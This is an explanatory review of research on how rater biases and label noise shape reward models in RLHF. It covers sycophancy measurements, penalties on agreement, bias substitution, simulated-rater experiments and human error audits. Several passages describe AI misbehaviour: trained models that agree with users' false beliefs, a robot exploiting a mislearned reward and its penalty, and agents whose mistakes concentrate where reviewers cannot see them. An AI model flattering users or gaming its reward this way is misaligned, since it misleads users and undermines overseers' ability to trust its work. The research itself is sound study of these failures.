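With N = 32, best-of-N returns an answer at the 99th percentile about 23 times as often as the starting policy, and it almost never returns a median answer. In the example above, best-of-4 lowers agreement from 40% to 17%, while best-of-32 raises it to 73%.

Best-of-32 depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still agree with the user 73% of the time if warm agreement scored 1.1 instead of 3. With that lower score, agreement after training at η = 0.5 would fall to 14%, because an advantage of 0.1 over a correction is too small to make up for how rare warm agreement is.

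### Which choices tilt the reward

To trace a tilt in the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs with both answers drawn from the starting policy.

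If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the statistic equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones. A positive statistic therefore means weak optimisation will increase agreement.

The statistic can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The other one in ten endorses something dangerous and loses 99% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. Agreeing answers then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, because a few strong preferences for correction outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%.

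This gives less protection than it might seem to. In the same example, training reduces agreement only when η is above about 10. At η = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.35, because the system can stop giving the dangerous answers and give more of the harmless agreeing ones, which still score higher than corrections. The statistic is an average over all the answers the starting policy might give, including some that the trained system no longer gives.

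The statistic can also have the wrong sign when raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32, but the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for agreeing answers. They prove that the sign is right if the statistic exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and both the true and the predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the statistic has to be above 0.22 to guarantee the right sign.

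Raters with this kind of bias prefer answers that agree with the user, whatever the user believes. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute does not cancel the bias, because the raters favour agreement on both sides, and the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might do this, and cite evidence from preference data that they do. Agreement may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. From the second reason they derive what they call the author-coupling conjecture, that the bias should be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since that person is sure to hold the belief expressed in the prompt. They do not test this, but one could by having the author of each prompt and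 an independent rater compare the same answers. Independent raters would still share the most common misconceptions, so using them would probably reduce the bias without removing it.

### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user objects to an answer the assistant has already given and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 and to put accuracy first in the rest. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

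On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

A model told to support the user may write more warmly or hedge less as well as agree more, and the researchers did not control for length or the intensity of sentiment. Not every prompt contains a false belief; one example asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore better read as a rough sign that the bias is common than as an estimate of how often reward models prefer falsehood.

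The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts that tilted towards agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This was partly to be expected, because the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the answers. But the result does show that the tilt carried over from answers written to specification to another model's ordinary answers, and that rare high-scoring answers did not reverse its direction overall.

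In the same study, a fine-tuned model was less sycophantic than a version of it that had undergone reinforcement learning. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and training can change how often a model agrees with users for reasons other than bias in the reward.

The theory behind these predictions assumes a reward learned from unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers have finite data, training stops early, and the network limits which policies can be represented. A reward model may give high scores to strange answers that no rater compared, and the policy may learn to produce those before it exploits any preference for agreement. The best-of-N formula is more reliable because it describes exactly how selection acts on whatever reward the developers have.

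### Penalising agreement

If developers cannot remove the bias from the labels, they can try to stop training from amplifying it. Shapira and colleagues require that the trained system agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief:

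λ = max(0, η · ln(average w of agreeing answers / average w of correcting answers))

In the earlier table, λ is 0 at η = 2, where training already reduces agreement. At η = 0.5, λ is 0.86, which lowers agreement from 78.8% back to 40%.

The penalty lowers the weight of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so it changes how often the system agrees but leaves the proportions among those answers the same. At η = 0.5, warm and persuasive answers make up 98% of the agreeing answers after the correction, compared with 10% in the starting policy. A user with a false belief hears agreement as often as before and finds it more convincing.

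A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that keeps agreement steady on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this general form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. To measure sycophancy, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying they liked the poem, saying they disliked it, or giving no opinion. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward,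 but less under the penalised reward.

This shows that a penalty can work under best-of-N, but it does not test the smallest sufficient penalty. Papadatos and Freedman sized their penalty by a rule of thumb, so that it varies about three-quarters as much as the reward from one answer to the next. They left its effect on the quality of the feedback for later work, and Shapira and colleagues have not measured whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of what RLHF improves.

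The penalty depends on how accurately the detector identifies agreement. This can be difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can resemble mild endorsement. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and a system trained against a detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty must also apply only to agreement with false beliefs, because penalising all agreement would teach the system to contradict users who are right. Developers can look up the answers to trivia questions, but they cannot apply the penalty selectively when nobody can check the answer, which is also when raters are most likely to rely on appearances.

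### When a correction shifts the bias elsewhere

Even a good detector covers only one property of an answer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias can direct optimisation towards another, correlated bias. They demonstrate this with length, since reward models often favour long answers.

They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) in the response. They tested λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

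| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level. Accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have considered the correction a success.

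The covariance formula helps to explain the result. In a simplified case that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, with normally distributed features and a reward that is a weighted sum of them, removing a weight c from one feature changes the average of any other feature by

−c · Cov(targeted feature, other feature) / η

Hedges take up space, so confident answers tend to be shorter, and penalising length raises confidence. The experiment does not show that the added confidence caused the loss of accuracy. The shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed, and confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points.

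The experiment also does not show that penalising agreement would have such a side effect. Rates of sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs. Lamparth and colleagues do find a link between length and sycophancy in a separate dataset of over 14,000 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If reward models also score longer answers higher, penalising agreement could make answers longer without making them more accurate.

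Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the score uses the true reward. Their proof varies only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, so the test scores are identical. Removing the reward for length improves the system if the starting policy's long answers tend to be worse, but harms it if they tend to be better.

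The proof does not apply if the test answers come from the starting policy and developers know η. They can then weight each answer by exp(r/η), as in the covariance formula, and estimate what training will do. The estimate is unreliable when a few rare answers carry most of the weight. For example, a developer who drew 25 answers from the starting policy in the first table would see no warm agreement 36% of the time. The developer would then predict that training at η = 0.5 cuts agreement to below 10%, when training actually raises it to 79%.

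A more dependable check is to run best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward and measure several properties of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting biases in preference learning reported enough to rule out that the correction had moved the bias to another property. Twelve showed that the trained system had improved but did not report the effect on other properties. Even a full set of measurements can miss biases that developers did not think to include.

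### Mistakes that reviewers do not notice

Biases toward agreement and length are easy to identify, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) is about mistakes that nobody has identified. It discusses plans to have AI agents do research on AI safety, and argues that training on human approval leaves an agent's mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

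The exponential weights show how this could happen. Suppose 70% of a system's answers are correct, 20% contain a mistake that reviewers notice and 10% contain one that they miss. Correct answers score 1 and answers with visible mistakes score 0. The table shows the effect of training at η = 0.5 if answers with hidden mistakes score 1, the same as correct ones, and if they score 1.5 because they look slightly better.

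| Answer | Starting policy | Hidden mistakes score 1 | Hidden mistakes score 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 84.6% | 70.1% |
| Visible mistake | 20% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Hidden mistake | 10% | 12.1% | 27.2% |

In the first case, training about halves the total error rate. But hidden mistakes grow from a third of all mistakes to nearly four-fifths, so later review helps much less. Discarding every answer with a visible mistake brings the error rate down to 12.5% whether it is done before training, when the rate is 30%, or after, when it is already 15.4%.

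In the second case, accuracy stays at 70%, but hidden mistakes almost triple. Reviewers see the visible mistakes nearly disappear and reasonably conclude that the system has improved. This worse outcome requires some wrong answers to look better than correct ones, the same condition that made rater A's labels harmful. The concentration of mistakes in the first case requires only that reviewers notice some mistakes and miss others.

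Bowkis and colleagues make this argument without an experiment, and they acknowledge that reviewers can catch many of the mistakes current systems make. They expect mistakes to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They also point out that agents trained against the same reward model inherit the same biases. Ten such agents may therefore agree on a conclusion because they share a hidden mistake, and a reviewer who treats them as ten independent sources will be far too confident in it.

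## Experiments with simulated raters

Researchers have no correct answers to check the labels against in ordinary preference data, so they cannot count the mistakes that reviewers miss. In a simulation, they choose the true reward, write a program that makes choices with a known kind of error, and fit a reward to those choices. They then train a system on the fitted reward and measure how much true reward it earns. To compare kinds of error, they can repeat the experiment and change only the error.

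In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give another reason to use simulated raters. To test a method on real people, researchers would need to know what those people want. They would have to infer this from behaviour or self-reports, which requires assumptions about the biases they are studying.

A simulation can't show whether people make the mistakes that researchers build into it. Researchers can also choose settings where the standard method is bound to fail, as Lang and colleagues did in their synthetic test of belief-aware learning. A good result therefore shows that a method would work if real raters made the simulated mistakes.

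### Random errors in training language models

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how the rate of rater error affects the trained model. The researchers treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human comparisons, as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat replies, a simulated rater chose between them, and the researchers trained the smaller model on these choices with DPO. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts where the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

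The researchers simulated three raters and adjusted them all to the same error rates, from 5% to 50%. One gave the wrong label at a fixed rate, another followed the noisy-rational rule, and a third added normally distributed noise to each answer's true score, then chose the answer with the higher noisy score.

Below an error rate of 30%, each ten-point increase in error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the starting model more often than not, which is consistent with the earlier result that constant noise preserves the order of the answers. The steep fall in win rate near 50% fits the earlier formula for the amount of data needed, which requires about 6 times as many comparisons as noiseless data at a flip rate of 30% and 100 times as many at 45%.

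The three raters did about equal harm at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the error rate matters rather than the type of error. Their evidence supports this only for random error, because none of the three raters favoured long, confident or agreeable answers.

The researchers also tried several remedies. A stronger divergence penalty did not help, and neither did more dropout, a technique that disables random parts of the network during training. Discarding pairs of similar quality helped when the rater was noisy-rational or added noise to the scores, since those raters err mostly on close pairs. The gain was large enough to make up for losing more than half the data. Discarding pairs did not help with uniform flips, which are as common on easy pairs as on close ones.

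Gao and colleagues used the true scores, which developers do not have, to decide which pairs were close. Using learned scores instead could make a biased dataset worse. In the earlier example of rater A, who favours plausible answers, the learned reward separates the two answers by 0.8 when the wrong one is more plausible and by 0.4 when they are equally plausible. A filter that removes pairs with small gaps would keep the pairs where A is right 31% of the time and discard those where A is right 60% of the time. The share of correct labels would fall from 58.5% to 57%.

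### A weaker reward with nearly the same test accuracy

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a randomly chosen share of them, and trained two reward models on the result, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 comparisons used to test them kept their original labels.

Wu measured the reward signal by the average score gap between preferred and rejected test answers. Swapping about 16% of the training labels halved this gap for the smaller network, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy on the test pairs fell much more slowly. The figures below are for the smaller network.

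| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged when the signal halves. This is a little generous, because the clean model was only about 17 points better than chance, and the loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of that advantage. Still, a developer could easily overlook the one-point fall at 10% corruption, even though the model already ranks one pair in nine differently.

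These results mostly agree with the theory of random error. As the share of swapped labels rose to 50%, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none, while confident wrong ones did not become more common. The model's preferences weakened but did not reverse. The agreement isn't exact, because a reward that matched the recorded choice probabilities would lose at least half of every gap between options by a swap rate of 25%, and the larger network's gaps shrank that much only at higher rates. Because the swaps were random, the results don't show how a bias shared by raters would affect the model.

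The theory also doesn't explain why the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores when half the labels were swapped. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.39 in that case, while the ordinary correlation in the model trained on clean labels was 0.16. Labels with half of them swapped contain no information, so the tendency presumably comes from the network or the training procedure.

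Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with the clean reward model. With half the training labels swapped, selection did no better than picking an answer at random. But the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selected answers were improving.

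In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is surprising, because wrong labels on pairs with large gaps add the most to the Bradley-Terry loss. If the result holds in other datasets, mistakes on pairs with small gaps are more harmful than one would expect from their number.

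### Whether raters notice a swapped choice

Wu links the label swaps to a psychological effect called choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another option. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of such replacements when they happened. Wu ran a similar experiment with 50 online workers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the page where workers explained their choice presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

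The workers objected in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. In 21% of cases they gave reasons that fitted the substituted response. One worker praised a response for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet. In another 34.5% of cases the reasons fitted the response the worker had originally chosen, and in the remaining 35.5% they were too vague to match to either response.

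The result shows that raters are unlikely to correct a wrong record of their choices, but not how often the record is wrong. In ordinary data collection, the software stores the rater's first click, which the replacement in this experiment did not affect. Workers whose reasons fitted their original choice also seem to have kept that preference, even though they did not object. Wu found that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but this figure alone does not show why they disagreed.

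Using language models as raters may not make the labels more stable. In the same study, nine of fifteen models almost always noticed when Wu misreported their choice. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, half of the thirteen models with usable results changed it at least 91% of the time.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an earlier robotics study, found that much less noise did much more harm. Its simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch. The researchers generated trajectories of varying quality, labelled pairs of them by the true reward, and trained each robot on the reward learned from those labels.

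Some of the robots failed even with perfect labels. The feeding reward learned from 52,326 comparisons predicted almost 98% of held-out labels, but the robot trained on it fed the person successfully only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In the training data, the spoon had almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward increased as the spoon moved further back, even past the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon behind the person's head.

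The researchers then added noise to the labels. A noisy-rational rater with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, because most pairs differed greatly in value. Another rater made random mistakes on 10% of pairs. In both cases the robots performed much worse, although test accuracy stayed high. For the noisy-rational rater, it was at least as high as with perfect labels.

When a rater skipped every pair in which both trajectories were poor, the result was again high test accuracy and poor behaviour. Skipping a pair does not create a wrong label, but it leaves the reward model with less evidence about bad behaviour. This suggests that it matters which behaviours the labels cover, as well as whether the labels are correct.

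Tien and colleagues support this explanation by measuring how far each learned reward was from the true one, with zero meaning the two are equivalent. For the feeding task, they compared rewards learned from perfect labels with rewards learned from the noisy-rational rater's labels.

| Where they compared the rewards | Perfect labels | Noisy-rational labels |
|---|---|---|
| States in the training comparisons | 0.165 | 0.136 |
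| States visited during reinforcement learning | 0.130 | 0.164 |

The noisy labels produced a reward that was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states the robot visited. A held-out test set drawn from the same trajectories as the training data could not have revealed this problem. With enough comparisons, random errors average out for the behaviour those comparisons cover, but not necessarily for behaviour that no rater compared.

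This may also be why Gao and colleagues saw gains with 45% of labels wrong, while Tien and colleagues saw failures with fewer than 3% wrong. The language models learned from pairs of their own answers, and a divergence penalty kept them near their starting policy. The robots found new behaviour, such as spinning an arm at high speed instead of reaching for the target. Tien and colleagues tried penalising behaviour unlike the training data, but performance got worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

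### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

The experiments so far used random or nearly random errors. Chan and colleagues simulated systematic errors by altering the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. Discounting the future more heavily produces a short-sighted person. Inflating the probability of good outcomes produces an optimist, and counting only the best moment of an experience produces someone who neglects its duration. An observer then tried to infer the simulated person's reward from demonstrations, meaning whole courses of action, rather than from choices between pairs.

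A bias often made the inference easier if the observer knew what it was. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when speed mattered enough and merged into traffic otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward.

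The observer did much worse when it wrongly assumed that the person was noisy-rational with β = 10. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to plan for. An observer that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same.

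However, even an imperfect model of the bias often outperformed the noisy-rational model. This was true when the observer knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount on the future and a fixed planning horizon.

### When a better β helps

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about the noisy-rational model. They used some of the same biases but estimated β from data. They first had the simulated person pursue several known rewards and found the β that best fitted the behaviour. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward.

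The measure of success was regret, where 0 means the learned reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, and 1 means behaviour no better than random. For a person who was both short-sighted and focused on peak moments, regret was 0.37 with the usual β of 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the advantage of the exact model is uncertain in this case, though it was often large in other tests.

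A small example shows how these results fit with those of Chan and colleagues. Suppose an observer thinks a nearby reward is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less than a distant one. The distant reward is in fact better, but the person being observed is short-sighted and chooses the nearby one three times. A noisy-rational observer multiplies the odds against the truth by exp(β) after each choice.

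| β assumed by the observer | Probability the observer gives to the truth |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 42.6% |
| 0 (ignoring the choices) | 50% |

With β = 10, the observer is nearly certain of the wrong answer and would have done far better without the evidence. A person this short-sighted would also do badly on the known rewards, so the fitted β would be low and the observer would give the choices less weight. But no positive β raises the probability of the truth above 50%, because each choice moves the observer towards the chosen option and β determines only how far.

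A fitted β therefore helps when a biased person still makes many good choices, because it limits the error that the bad choices cause without discarding the good ones. A negative β would reverse the interpretation of every choice, including the good ones. To do better, the observer needs to model the bias, for instance by assuming that the person takes the nearby reward regardless of how much the distant one is worth.

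Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best-fitting value differed between rewards, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over well to unknown ones. Strong optimism also produced behaviour that no reward explained well under the noisy-rational model. For extreme short-sightedness, the noisy-rational model fitted the behaviour closely, but Ghosal and colleagues still recovered the reward less well with it than with the true bias model, because many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

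They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. When the person makes a bad choice, the probability the noisy-rational formula gives that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If the person never errs, a lower β only makes the observer less certain.

Most of these experiments used demonstrations, and the results may not carry over directly to comparisons. Someone who compares two completed trajectories doesn't have to predict how the world will respond to an action, so an optimistic rater's comparisons may be unbiased. For short-sighted raters, fitting β also improved learning from comparisons, though comparisons were informative about the reward over a narrower range of short-sightedness than demonstrations were.

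Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, telling them which reward to pursue so that the true reward was known. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that fitting β can account for errors caused by difficult controls, but the comparisons were too easy to test what happens when raters are misled.

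### A separate β for every label

These studies used one β for each person or each type of feedback. Later researchers let β vary from label to label. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to judge whether each choice looks biased, and give the label less weight if so.

One bias studied in these experiments is the conjunction fallacy. In a well-known test, people read about Linda, who cared about discrimination as a student, and choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second description, although it cannot be more probable than the first. A judge should give a low β to the label of a rater who makes this mistake and a high β to the label of a rater who avoids it.

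The formula is

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where D is the judge's probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias, θ is a threshold, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β is 0.95 for a label with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5. The method therefore comes close to deleting suspicious labels.

Horter and colleagues tested it on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one, and constructed the raters' labels themselves. In the main test, every training question had three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its reward to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning.

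| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers with β = 1 | Sound answers with a β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The untuned model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. When three of every four labels favored the biased answer and β was fixed at 1, the trained model chose the biased answer almost every time. Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 gave nearly the same result, as did using a random β for each question. With the per-label β, the model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time.

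The score on a general test of truthfulness barely changed, falling by half a point. A second language model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the model trained with the per-label β chose the sound answer 49.2% of the time, compared with 9 to 10% for models trained with a fixed β. It beat the untuned model by about 8 points, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

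### How a minority of labels can win

A fixed β cannot solve the problem because it reduces the weight of all four labels on a question equally, so the three biased labels still outweigh the sound one. A random β for each question fails for the same reason.

With a separate β for each label, the sound answer can win. Let x be the sound answer's lead in the learned reward, and suppose the reward model can set this lead freely for each question. Training then minimises

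−ln σ(β₁x) − 3 ln σ(−β₂x)

where β₁ is the weight of the sound label and β₂ that of each biased one. At x = 0 the slope of this loss is (3β₂ − β₁) / 2. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a positive x exactly when the slope at zero is negative. The sound answer therefore scores higher if β₁ is more than three times β₂. With five biased labels, it would have to be more than five times as large.

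The judge in the main experiment compares the two answers and estimates the probability that each is the more biased one. If the two probabilities add up to one, the published settings give the following weights.

| Judge's probability that the biased answer is the more biased one | β of the sound label | β of each biased label | Answer that scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.002 | Sound |
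| 52% | 0.083 | 0.027 | Sound, by a small margin |
| 50% | 0.047 | 0.047 | Biased |
| 40% | 0.002 | 0.50 | Biased |

The judge has to lean only slightly in the right direction for one label to outweigh three, but an undecided judge is no help.

The method helped most on the biases the judge could detect. Overall, the judge correctly picked out the more biased answer in 82% of validation pairs. On the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with fixed β. On the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The overall figure of 67.6% is an average over many biases where the method almost fully succeeded and several where it failed completely.

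Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an unreliable judge. They added noise until the judge was right only 57% of the time and found that the average benefit to the weights when it was right still exceeded the average damage when it was wrong. But they did not train a model on the noisier scores. With three biased labels for each sound label, a judge whose weights are slightly better than random will not usually make β₁ three times as large as β₂.

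### What the judge adds to the labels

The method uses a small amount of verified data. The researchers checked the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its scores for the types it usually got wrong. They also chose k and θ to separate sound labels from biased ones in a validation set. Without the verified data, a consistently mistaken judge would strengthen the bias.

It is also unclear how much the simulated raters contributed. When each question has one sound label and one biased label, the labels cancel, and only the judge's verdicts provide information about which answer is better. In this test the trained model chose the sound answer 82.7% of the time, close to the judge's 82.2% on the validation set. A model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would be a natural comparison, but the baselines used only fixed and random values of β.

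If such a judge can identify the better answer, developers may not need the raters' choices on these questions. Horter and colleagues suggest that a language model can recognise a bias more easily than it can avoid one. Their figures are consistent with this, since the untuned model chose the sound answer only 42.4% of the time, while the judge, a related model of the same size trained to follow instructions, usually recognised the biased one. Textbook biases have familiar descriptions that may be in the model's training data. A persuasive proof with an error in one line is harder to assess, because the judge has to find the error before it can tell that the rater missed it.

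The method also needs some sound labels. If all the labels on a question are biased, lowering their β makes the reward model learn the biased answer more slowly but never creates a preference for the sound one. The model would have to learn what is wrong with the biased answer from other questions.

### Difficult judgements and reversed labels

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts β according to how difficult the judgement is. As Horter and colleagues describe it, the method estimates difficulty from a model's prediction or from signals such as how long the rater took. It gives every label on a difficult question a low weight, whichever answer the rater chose.

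Horter and colleagues tested a version of this idea by lowering β for questions that invite a bias, without considering the chosen answer. On the small dataset, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. When they set β by the chosen answer alone, accuracy was 54.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to difficulty weighting because every question in the dataset was designed to mislead and had the same mix of labels, so the reward model had no easier questions to learn from.

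Weighting by difficulty makes more sense when a dataset contains both easy and hard questions. Suppose raters respond only to correctness on easy questions but behave like rater A on hard ones. If developers give the hard questions almost no weight, the fitted reward depends on correctness and not on plausibility. It will then rank answers to the hard questions properly too, but only if the reward model can detect correctness in those answers. If it can detect only their length and tone, training on the easy questions won't help it rank them.

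Xu and colleagues' flipping-aware training reverses any label whose estimated flip probability is above one half, so it can learn the sound answer even if every label favours the biased one, which no positive β can do. It is also riskier, because wrongly giving a sound label a flip probability of 90% makes the model learn the opposite of what the rater meant, whereas wrongly giving it a β near zero only loses one piece of evidence.

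One could use the judge's probabilities from Horter and colleagues' experiment as flip probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the biased answer a 60% chance of being the more biased one and the sound answer 40%. If the rater chose the biased answer, the label is 60% likely to be a reversal. If the rater chose the sound answer, the label is 60% likely to be right. Both labels are then equally strong evidence for the sound answer, so the learned reward would depend entirely on the judge and not on the rater's choice.

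## Experiments with human raters

To find out which mistakes raters make, researchers ask them to judge outputs whose correctness is already known from another source, such as a program's test results or the verdict of readers with unlimited time. The researchers can then count false positives, the wrong outputs that raters approve, separately from the correct outputs that raters reject.

Like raters A and B, two groups can have the same error rate but err in different directions. If half of all outputs are wrong, a group that approves 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 30% of the correct ones misjudges 30% of outputs. A group that approves 60% of the wrong ones and rejects none of the correct ones also misjudges 30%, but all its mistakes are approvals. To find the cause of such a bias, researchers can change one thing, such as the tone of the outputs, and see whether the mistakes change too.

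### Confident answers and unreported errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of five language models' outputs by adding instructions to the prompts that were hidden from raters. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another for a cautious and uncertain one, a third for technical language, and a fourth for words suited to a child. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The study collected 1,500 outputs and, with quality checks, 7,200 annotations.

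Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained various kinds of errors. The researchers instructed them to check for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows the share of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

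| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

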